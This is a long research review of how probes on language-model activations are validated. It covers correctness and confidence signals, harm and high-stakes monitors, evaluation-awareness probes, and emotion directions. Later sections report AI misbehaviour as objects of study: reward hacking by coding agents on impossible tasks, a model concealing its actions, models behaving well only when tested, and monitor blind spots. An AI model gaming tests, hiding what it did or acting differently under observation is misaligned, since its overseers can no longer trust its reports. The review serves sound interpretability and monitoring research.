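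Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. It can differ a lot from the answer probability, because a model can word one answer in many ways. If a model writes "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent of the time and "Lyon" otherwise, its most probable reply has a probability of 0.5, but 90 percent of its samples give the answer Paris.

Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A correctness probe is a linear probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers, and its score estimates the chance that an answer is right.

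Of these, only the probe score is clearly an internal signal. Agreement and stated confidence are behaviour. The answer probability is harder to classify because the model computes it from its final activation, but it is also, by definition, how often the model would write that answer when sampled. Finding that the answer probability rises and falls with what the model writes is therefore not a discovery.

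*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with answer probability on eight tasks. In 20 of 29 models, the two measures were more closely associated on easier tasks, but the average trend was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Two older measures, both from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), are still in use. For P(True), the model judges whether an answer it has just given is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", concerns the question rather than any particular answer. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared P(True) with a probe on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Across four small models, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.83, and the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.87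 to 0.90.

A probe sometimes adds little to the answer probability. On multiple-choice exam questions, the best method that Dakhmouche and colleagues tried scored barely higher than the answer probability for Llama 3.1 8B (0.812 against 0.809) but much higher for Qwen3-8B (0.829 against 0.650).

### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

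AUROC measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its stated confidence is 90 percent for every right answer and 80 percent for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 0.45. A model that is also right half the time, but whose stated confidence is always 50 percent, has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

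For a graded series, ranking matters more than calibration, because a researcher can fix poor calibration by rescaling the scores but can't fix a wrong order that way.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. On factual questions, with both measured after the model had answered, the probes' calibration error was 0.17 lower and their AUROC 0.10 higher. The calibration comparison is biased towards the probes, because training fits them to the share of right answers in the dataset, which the model isn't told. Kale also selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent. A model that is right 80 percent of the time, and states 80 percent confidence, would look overconfident on such a selection. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share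 of right answers.

The timing of the confidence question also matters. Closed models' stated confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.61 when they gave it before answering and 0.77 when they gave it afterwards.

### What else moves with confidence

The most obvious confounder is question difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty as the share of other language models that got a problem wrong. They used eight models and 500 competition mathematics problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. To measure agreement, they had a model answer seven rewordings of each problem and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers matched. The rank correlation between disagreement and difficulty was 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC.

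The correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55 among problems the model had answered correctly, so correctness alone does not explain them. A probe whose score changes with agreement may therefore be tracking how hard the question is for language models in general, rather than this model's confidence in its answer.

Confidence and difficulty come apart mainly when the model is wrong. Pooled over both collections, the correlation was 0.49 for right answers but only 0.18 for wrong ones. One likely reason is that a model can repeat the same mistake on every rewording of a hard problem, which looks like confidence. (Wrong answers also come mostly from hard problems, which leaves less variation in difficulty to correlate with.)

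Correctness can also differ from both. Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E on a problem that six of the eight models got wrong, but across seven rewordings it chose E twice, chose A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. On another problem, which asked for (x + 2)² given that √(x + 2) = 2, it was apparently the only model to answer wrongly, but it got all seven rewordings right. Bao and colleagues present this as a wrong but consistent answer, though it looks more like a slip on one wording of an easy problem.

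A researcher can adjust for difficulty with a partial correlation, but the adjustment is only as good as the measure of difficulty. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way. The median correlation between the two groups' difficulty rankings was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. The standard formula for combining two halves of a test then gives the full measure a reliability of roughly 0.63 on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. In the earlier example about urgency, a reliability of 0.63 would leave more than half of the spurious correlation in place.

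Confidence reflects more than difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with difficulty held constant, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models.

Subject area can distort a probe's score just as much. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of geography questions correctly but only 30 percent of music questions, and a test has equal numbers of both. A probe that detects only whether the question is about music would have an AUROC of 0.81. That would match the scores of many published correctness probes, roughly, even though the probe would contain no information about any individual answer.

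Length and format matter because models tend to write more when a problem is hard. Solution length had a rank correlation of 0.57 with difficulty on HARP and 0.49 on E2H-AMC, about the same as the correlations for disagreement. How familiar the text looks may also matter. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* describes a task built on humorous edits of names, where accuracy was low but stated confidence and answer probability were closely associated. Both may have tracked how familiar the names looked.

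Finally, correctness is a confounder when the behaviour is a judgement about the answer, because the probe score and the model's approval may both depend on whether the answer is right. Researchers can control for this by analysing only wrong answers.

### A graded series with known levels

A simple guessing game can separate confidence from most of these confounders. The prompt tells the model that someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 8 at random, and the model has to name it. Each clue halves the possibilities:

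| Clues in the prompt | Numbers left | Best possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% |
| It is even | 4 | 25% |
| It is even and greater than 4 | 2 | 50% |
| It is even, greater than 4 and not 6 | 1 | 100% |

To keep the length constant, the researcher replaces each missing clue with an uninformative sentence, such as one about the colour of the card the number is written on. The researcher then reads the probe score after the model's answer and compares it with agreement and stated confidence at each level.

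In this series, the prompt with the most clues takes the most reasoning but leaves the least uncertainty, so signals for difficulty and confidence should change differently. Confidence can also differ from correctness. Because someone picks the number at random, nothing inside the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one at the first level. The series would also show that agreement among repeated answers can be a misleading measure of confidence. Without any clues, a model that favours 7 might give that answer nine times out of ten but be right one time in eight.

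A researcher could apply the same approach to noise by blanking out 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the letters in a trivia question. A signal that tracks garbled text rather than confidence would also change with each step, so the control series should blank out the same number of letters in an irrelevant sentence and leave the question intact.

### A signal after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's activations predict its judgement of its own answers better than its stated confidence does. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, tested on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Replications used Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,500 of these questions and Gemma on 3,395 items from MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

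The model first gave a short answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it saw the question with its answer and wrote Y or N to say whether the answer was correct. It was then asked for the answer it now believed to be right. The model always wrote its most probable token, so a changed answer could not result from random sampling.

Gemma answered 75.5 percent of the questions correctly on the first attempt and 79.2 percent on the second. It approved 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

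The researchers trained linear probes at four tokens of the verification prompt: the third token of the question (as a control), the last token of the answer, the line break after the answer, and the last token of the prompt. They focused on the line break because it comes before the instruction to verify, so the activation there can reflect the question and answer but not the instruction.

They compared the probe at layer 30 with a regression on behavioural measures. These were the answer probability, the stated confidence and, depending on the target, either whether the first answer was right or how strongly the model favoured Y over N. The results for Gemma on TriviaQA, as AUROCs, were:

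| Target | Answers | Behavioural measures | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y or N | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Y or N, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

(Some figures vary within the paper. For Y or N among wrong answers, for instance, it also gives 0.892 for the probe. Either value is far above the behavioural one.)

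A system that judged its answers only by the probability that produced them could still detect some of its errors. If its most probable answer had a probability of only 0.2, that answer would probably be wrong, and the system could reject it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that such a system could not detect its own errors, because it always chooses the most probable answer. Their data do show, however, that Gemma's verdicts depend on more than answer probability, which was close to useless for predicting Y or N when the answer was wrong.

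The probe's near-perfect score in predicting Y or N is less surprising than it looks. The same instruction follows every answer, so the verdict depends only on the question and the answer, which the model has already processed when it reaches the line break. The researchers also trained the probe to predict this verdict. Predicting something it was not trained on, such as a verdict in a different task, would be more surprising.

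The last row of the table supports the paper's boldest claim, that the activations contain information about which errors the model can fix. The regression on the behavioural measures had an AUROC of 0.475, lower than any single measure in it (0.518 to 0.531), so it probably fitted noise. The probe's AUROC was about 0.08 higher than that of the best single measure. The evidence is stronger on MNLI, where the probe reached 0.862 and the behavioural measures were at chance. On Qwen, the probe reached 0.679 and the behavioural measures 0.575.

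### Restoring a single activation

The researchers also hid the answer from the model on 1,000 questions by replacing its input at every answer token with an average over other questions. They measured error detection with d′, which here is the gap, in standard deviations, between how readily the model approves right answers and wrong ones. It fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 would mean the model approves both equally often.

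They then restored the original activation at one token and one layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, about 74 percent of the way. Restoring it at the next token had no effect at any layer, even though a probe could predict the verdict from the activation there. This is another example of information that can be read from a model but does not affect its output.

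Replacing only the line break's activation with an average had almost no effect. Replacing only the last answer token's activation at layer 27 left d′ at 0.82, while replacing both tokens' activations lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping information.

Restoring a whole activation does not show that the model uses the quantity the probe measures. It restores all 5,376 entries, which may also encode what the answer is, so later layers could have evaluated the answer anew. Ruling this out would require changing the activation only along the probe's direction.

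### Which confounders the controls exclude

The study controlled best for answer length and format. Most TriviaQA answers were one to three tokens long, and every prompt had the same layout. The researchers also built a surface-text baseline from 100 word features of the questions, 100 word features of the answers, and the length of each question and answer. Its AUROC was 0.564 for predicting both the verdict and answer changes, and 0.585 for predicting whether the second answer was right.

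The first two values are far below the probe's. The third is close to the 0.614 the probe achieved on changed wrong answers, though the paper does not report whether the baseline used the same subset. A list of 100 words is also too short to identify most subjects in a trivia collection, so subject area could still explain part of the result.

Correctness cannot explain how well the probe predicts the verdict among wrong answers, because it is the same for all of them.

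To control for difficulty, the researchers estimated P(IK) by sampling 20 answers to each question and taking the share that were right. They then used nested regressions, which test whether adding a predictor improves the fit by more than chance would. The first regression contained P(IK), stated confidence, the verdict and the answer probability. Adding the probe score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for answer changes and from 0.915 to 0.934 for the correctness of the second answer. Both improvements were highly significant.

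This is good evidence that the probe score contains more than P(IK), but it does not settle the claim about fixable errors. The paper does not state which answers went into these regressions. If they included right first answers, the second answer in those cases was usually right just because the model kept the first. The listed controls do not include whether the first answer was right, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the probe score.

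Kumaran and colleagues also compared the probe's direction with a direction trained to predict P(IK). The cosine between the two was 0.007, from which they conclude that the error signal is not a proxy for difficulty. But two directions can be at right angles and still give perfectly correlated scores. If the activations for three questions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give scores of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between the two scores would have been more informative than the angle.

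The intervention offers better evidence, at least for Gemma. Hiding the answer nearly abolished Gemma's error detection, but it would have had little effect if Gemma's verdicts followed only the difficulty of the question. In Qwen, hiding the answer reduced d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, and the researchers suggest that the question still conveyed its difficulty. More than half of Qwen's error detection may therefore come from recognising hard questions.

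The paper also tests graded wrong answers to the same question. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated domain. Gemma approved 31, 11 and 2 percent of these, respectively, and its average stated confidence was 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06. Because the questions are the same at every level, differences in their difficulty or subject area can't explain the trend. But it might come from something simpler than knowledge, such as noticing that an answer names a fruit when the question asks for a person.

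The researchers report how well a probe predicts the verdict within each level, but not the average probe score at each level. The series therefore shows how the behaviour changes with the input, without showing whether the signal changes too. Plotting the original probe's average score at all three levels would fill that gap.

They also used these planted answers to support the claim about fixable errors. Probes predicted, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, whether Gemma would replace a planted answer with the right one. But a model can usually replace someone else's wrong answer if it already knew the right one, so predicting success here is almost the same as predicting whether the question is easy for Gemma.

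### Moving a probe to new data

A probe trained on the TriviaQA verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI, while one trained on MNLI reached 0.934 on TriviaQA. The probes for fixable errors were close to chance when transferred in either direction.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on 19 kinds of input from a model, using seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On held-out questions from the same dataset, probes on the last token's final-layer activation had an average AUROC of 0.82 across five models.

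The drop came when the type of question changed. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| What the probe uses | New dataset, same type | New type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activation at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of attention on the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Variation between layers, plus next-token uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.75 |

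Probes with more complex architectures generally transferred worse than linear ones. The broad pattern was similar on Gemma 3 12B, but the order of the individual inputs changed substantially.

Srey and colleagues suggest that raw activations and attention may encode biases specific to a task. The probe that detects only music questions shows how this could happen. Its AUROC is 0.81 on the original test. On a dataset without any music questions, where a probe that measured confidence should still work, it gives every answer the same score and its AUROC is 0.5.

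That argument holds only if the model represents confidence the same way across tasks, which may be false. A probe trained on MNLI predicts MNLI verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868, so the model's internal signals contain the information even though the TriviaQA probe doesn't detect it. The model may have a usable confidence signal for each task, each along a different direction.

Srey and colleagues' result for entropy, one of the simplest inputs they tested, is a better reason for caution. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Because it is a single number, a probe that uses it can learn whether high values go with right or wrong answers, but it can hardly learn topic or wording. The probe's AUROC on new types of question was 0.42, worse than guessing, which suggests that the relationship had often reversed. A probe can therefore fail to transfer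 even when it hasn't learned any topic or wording from its training data.

Differences in labelling can also affect a probe's score. A probe trained on 256 claims from generated biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies from the same set and 0.65 on biographies of other people. The model that labelled the claims had reference texts for the first set but not for the second, so some of the drop may come from the labels rather than the probe.

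Successful transfer doesn't prove that a signal tracks confidence either, because a signal for difficulty could transfer just as well. In another experiment, Srey and colleagues passed the generated claims through a second model and applied probes to that model's activations. These probes sometimes predicted the first model's errors as well as probes on the first model did. The second model received only the text, so its probes can't have been detecting the first model's private confidence.

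## Signals of danger, stakes and being tested

A safety monitor reads a model's activations to warn people when a conversation may lead to harm. Its signal should rise with the severity of the harm and stay low when harmless text contains alarming words. If the monitor is also meant to predict the model's misbehaviour, the signal has to be linked to what the model does next. Most published probes have passed tests on two contrasting groups of texts. Such tests provide only weak evidence about severity and often provide no evidence about behaviour.

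### Harmful requests and refused requests

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction built by contrasting the two kinds of request could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by looking at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

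They used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, and scored each exception by which average it was closer to:

score = cos(activation, refused harmful average) − cos(activation, answered harmless average)

At the last token of the request, the exceptions mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, but at the last token before the reply, they mostly fell on the side that matched the model's decision. In Llama 2, the second pattern appeared only in later layers.

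The reversal is good evidence that the later reading tracks refusal. The earlier reading might track something simpler than harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style. Zhao and colleagues have other evidence against that explanation. When they added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, steering along the harm direction changed the models' answer to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

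In a graded series, a refusal signal is easy to mistake for a harm signal. Suppose five requests about opening a lock range from the user's own shed to a stranger's house, and the model refuses the last two. A signal that is 0 for every answered request and 5 for every refused one has a rank correlation of 0.87 with severity, even though it changes only at the point of refusal. To find a harm signal, the researcher should read the signal at the end of the request as well as before the reply, and check whether it still rises among the requests that the model answers.

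Testing on one series of graded inputs is also not enough. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. A signal that rises with the severity of a burglary may barely change with the severity of a financial fraud.

### Probes for high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, and the training data were about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o first generated pairs of situations with the same topic and kinds of people. In one pair, students cleaning a beach discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste, while other students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation,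 keeping the two messages as similar as possible.

The researchers used this indirect method because GPT-4o had overused particular words when asked directly for high-stakes messages. They also discarded texts that a word-count classifier could label from telltale words such as "trivial".

The main probe scores every token along one learned direction and uses another to weight each token. Reading only the last token worked poorly. The researchers tested the probe on about 6,500 texts from six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Its average AUROC was 0.916, and a word counter trained on the same texts as the probe did far worse. Similar probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.887 and 0.913.

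These results are strong for a test on unfamiliar data, but the probe isn't reliable enough to use alone. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of low-stakes texts raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, a monitor of 100,000 conversations would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as a filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate model.

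Alarming words could still trigger the probe in harmless situations. It flagged a message from someone who had used "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Reassuring words could lower the score in a serious situation, as "minor wound" did in one prompt. The researchers wrote the difficult prompts by hand, so these failures are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

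The study provides little evidence on whether the probe's score rises with the stakes. GPT-4o rated every text from 1 to 10 for stakes, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 from both the training and the test data. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates texts rated 1 to 3 from texts rated 8 to 10. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly while ordering the texts within each group at random.

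The discarded texts would make a convenient graded test. A researcher could score them with the already trained probe and check whether a text rated 6 usually scores above one rated 4. Human ratings would be better for this, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand and found substantial agreement, but they had already removed the ambiguous cases, where agreement is hardest.

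### Harmful sentences in a long text

A probe can also miss harm because of the surrounding text. McKenzie and colleagues report that a probe's score can drop when a high-stakes request follows a harmless one, for example when a user asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built a graded design for this problem, although they measured only behaviour. They assembled prompts from unrelated social media sentences that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, numbered the sentences, and asked a model to list the harmful ones. They varied these properties separately:

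- the share of harmful text, from 5 to 50 percent
- the length of the prompt, from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main tests
- the position of the harmful sentences, in the first, middle or last third or throughout
- the type of harm, explicit or implied

Each setting had 128 random prompts. The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, showed similar patterns. They found more of the harmful sentences when these made up a larger share of the prompt, and fewer when the researchers added harmless sentences. They usually did best on harmful sentences near the beginning and on explicit ones. They often listed about the right number of sentences, even when they listed the wrong ones.

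Precision, the share of listed sentences that are harmful, also rose with the harmful share, but this is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model always lists 60 percent of harmful sentences and 10 percent of harmless ones. Its precision is 24 percent when 5 percent of the sentences are harmful and 86 percent when half of them are, even though it treats each sentence the same way. The rise in recall, the share of harmful sentences that the model finds, is better evidence that the surrounding sentences matter.

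The design can't fully separate dilution from length. Going from 10 harmful sentences out of 20 to 10 out of 100 lowers the harmful share but also makes the text longer. Going to 50 out of 100 instead keeps the share at half but raises the number of harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran many such combinations, from 20 to 200 sentences, and a researcher needs all of them to estimate what each factor contributes.

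To find where the misses arise, the researcher could read an internal harm signal at the end of every sentence and compare the harmful sentences the model listed with those it missed. If the signal is equally high for both, the model detected the harm but did not use that information in its answer. If it is low for the missed sentences, the model probably never detected the harm in them. A reading at the end of the prompt might track the overall share of harm, which would help explain how a model can get the number right but list the wrong sentences.

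Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the instruction before the sentences, so a harm signal might be high only because the prompt asks the model to list harmful sentences. That would be a problem for a monitor, which has to work in conversations where nobody has asked the model to look for harm. A control could ask the model to list sentences that mention a place instead.

The readout would also help choose how to combine sentence scores. Averaging dilutes the signal from a single harmful sentence as the text gets longer. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms. If each harmless sentence has an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 20 harmless sentences has an 18 percent chance of a false alarm, and a text of 200 has an 87 percent chance.

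### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests would give its developers false confidence. Researchers have looked for it with the same kind of probe, using prompts from tests and from ordinary use.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used six sets of contrasting texts to build 480 probes, one for each set at each of the model's 80 layers. The two texts in one pair share a question about whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, but the answer is A (yes) in one and B (no) in the other. For each set, the researchers kept the probe that best separated testing from deployment in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. They then tested these six probes further and compared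 them with random probes and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied Nguyen and colleagues' contrast data to other open models and scored the probes on the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Both studies therefore depend on how the dataset's testing prompts differ from its deployment prompts, and they may differ in more than context.

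Format is an obvious candidate, since tests often use multiple-choice questions and ordinary users rarely do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She trained an ordinary probe on 1,076 prompts from exam-style benchmarks and 1,076 first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, after matching their lengths. She also trained a paired probe on all four groups in the table below, testing it on the fifth of the prompts that she had held out. The percentages show how many prompts each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24:

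| Prompts | Label | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe followed the format almost perfectly. When the user messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone with their structure unchanged, the probe still classified nearly all of them as ordinary use, so it was responding to structure rather than formality. The results were nearly the same at the other layers Devbunova reports.

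This is convincing evidence that the ordinary probe's accuracy should not be taken as a sign of evaluation awareness. But some of the probe's "errors" are debatable. A user's question rewritten with four answer options looks like a test, and a model that could recognise tests might reasonably classify it as one. The first line of a MuTual dialogue comes from a benchmark, but it reads like ordinary conversation and may contain no sign of its source.

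The paired probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe detects evaluation. Its held-out prompts come from the same sources as its training prompts, and the label depends entirely on the source. A probe that had only learned to tell ShareGPT content from MuTual and exam content would do just as well. Length could also help, because the MuTual lines are shorter and Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary messages. A better test would train the paired probe on these sources and then try it on a new benchmark and a new collection of user messages.

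Two later papers address this criticism. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds controls for surface features and accepts both of Devbunova's conclusions, including the more doubtful one that paired training recovers a genuine context signal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches its prompts more closely, using 16 pairs that share a task and differ only in whether the framing suggests a test or real use. In five of its six models, the probe separated held-out prompts best in middle or late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, which makes it more likely that it was responding to surface wording.

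A researcher can also extend matched framings into a graded series. The first series would keep one arithmetic problem in one format and add increasingly strong evidence of a test, from an implausibly convenient set of numbers to a statement that the answer will be graded. The control series would keep the evidence constant and make the format more like a benchmark's, first with a numbered question, then answer options, then instructions to reply with a single letter. A signal for evaluation awareness should rise much more in the first series than in the control.

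Even a probe that passed both tests might not predict behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would write a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them its result was consistent with chance. Directions built from contrasting texts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so testing it only on the first benchmark would have made it look very effective.

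### Coding agents that cannot succeed

Scherbakov and colleagues also tracked their signals over long tasks, which might show how a model's internal state changes as it keeps failing. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as coding agents, which read files, write code and run tests over a series of turns. Each agent attempted two tasks 32 times with different random seeds.

Neither task had an honest solution. One asked for a function that adds up a list, but a test required it to add 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds. The other asked for the most frequent number in a list, or the smallest such number in a tie, but one test expected the larger of two tied numbers. An agent whose code failed a test received the results and an instruction to keep working. The first time it tried to give up, it was asked to exhaust the alternatives.

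In all three models, the signal for fear rose over the attempts. Scherbakov and colleagues call this consistent with "an accumulating response to repeated failure". Other signals varied with the type of action. In Qwen, for instance, the signals for sycophancy and confirmation bias were higher when the agent ran tests than when it wrote code.

The rise in fear may be real, but several other things accumulate over the same turns. The context gets longer, and it fills up with error messages and requests to continue. Any direction that drifts over a long conversation, or responds to words like "failed", could produce a similar curve. The experiment has no solvable task for comparison, so it can't distinguish these explanations. A fuller version could compare four conditions:

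| Condition | Context grows | Failure messages accumulate | The agent keeps failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many small tasks, all solvable | Yes | No | No |
| Small solvable tasks, plus test logs from someone else's failed project | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impossible task with neutral reports, such as "3 of 4 outputs match" | Yes | Few | Yes |

A signal that tracks the agent's own failure should rise in the first and last conditions and stay flat in the other two. The researcher could also add harmless text to some of the tool results to separate the number of turns from the length of the context.

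The researchers standardised each signal within each attempt, so its scores average zero over all the tokens the model wrote. This removes lasting differences between attempts, which is useful because some end earlier than others, but it also hides the size of any change. A large increase in the fear signal and a tiny but steady one can give the same curve.

The researchers also chose the token position and layer for each model to give the clearest contrast between writing code and running tests, so they call the curves descriptive. That choice makes the up-and-down patterns hard to treat as evidence. It affects the fear result less, but fear is one of 1,036 directions, and about 130 of them would rise in all three models if each direction drifted up or down at random in each model. The agreement between models would be stronger evidence if the researchers had predicted the fear result beforehand.

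Researchers could use the repeated attempts to test the link to behaviour. In the list-adding task, an agent can pass by writing code that works only for the lists in the tests. Researchers could, for example, take all the attempts that reach the fifth turn and check whether those with higher fear scores are more likely to contain such code on the sixth. The turn number would then be the same for every attempt, and context length and error text would still vary, but much less than over the whole task.

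### Emotion signals and misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used emotion directions to study misbehaviour in a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its system card, the testing report published with the model in April 2026, covers several kinds of misbehaviour. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that two of the system card's findings conflict.

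Negative emotion seems to protect against destructive actions but to precede reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. In experiments, steering the model towards positive emotions made it more likely to take destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones made it stop and think. Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. But when the model kept failing at a task, the "desperation" signal rose before reward hacking and fell once the model had found a way forward, even a dishonest one.

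Peiris suggests this happens because the model represents situations rather than emotions. A model that has run out of legitimate options is in what people would call a desperate situation, so the desperation signal rises. When the model finds a shortcut, the situation changes and the signal falls. On this view, the situation produces both the signal and the reward hacking, and the signal has no effect of its own. Peiris points out that steering towards a "perfectionist" persona, which is not an emotion, had the same protective effect as steering towards paranoia.

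The findings conflict only if we assume that all negative emotions have the same effect. Paranoia and desperation are both unpleasant, but in people paranoia encourages caution and desperation encourages risk-taking. Peiris replies that matching each misbehaviour to its own emotion makes the emotional account hard to falsify. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the situational account, because someone can describe a suitable situation for almost any result after seeing it.

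Another of Peiris's examples is weaker than it seems. The desperation signal rose while the model worked on a proof that couldn't be completed, then fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. Signals for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds positive emotion anomalous here because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel relieved by wrong answers that they believe are right. We would expect an emotion signal to follow the model's own estimate of success, which may be wrong.

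According to Peiris, the system card reports emotion signals but no sparse autoencoder features for episodes of reward hacking, and features but no emotion signals for episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes applying both tools to both kinds of episode, which Anthropic could do. Flat emotion scores during concealment would show that an emotion monitor can miss it, but not what drives reward hacking. The timing of the signals would be more informative about the cause. If features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises, desperation can hardly be what starts the hack.

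## Self-ratings compared with internal signals

A model's rating of its own wellbeing from 0 to 9 is already graded, so researchers don't need a judge or a list of keywords to score it. They can also ask for it at any point in a conversation. The rating appears to describe the same property that a wellbeing probe measures, so the two can be compared directly, whereas a probe's fear score has to be compared with something indirect, such as how often the model recommends an ambulance.

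Psychologists have used numerical self-ratings for nearly a century, and AI researchers have since asked language models to report their anxiety and personality. In 2023, Perez and Long proposed checking such self-reports against internal measures when assessing models' welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Don't Ask* and found that the ratings are a poor guide to the state a probe measures just before the model is asked to rate itself.

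### A question at every turn

The study used eight chat models: three from the Llama family (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), four from Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had a ten-turn conversation on each of 100 topics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. At every turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a question asking the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity. The original conversation continued without the question.

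Models tend to repeat the same digit. In an earlier version of the study, Llama 3B's most probable digit took between 1.1 and 3.9 different values on average, depending on the concept. The researchers therefore averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4.

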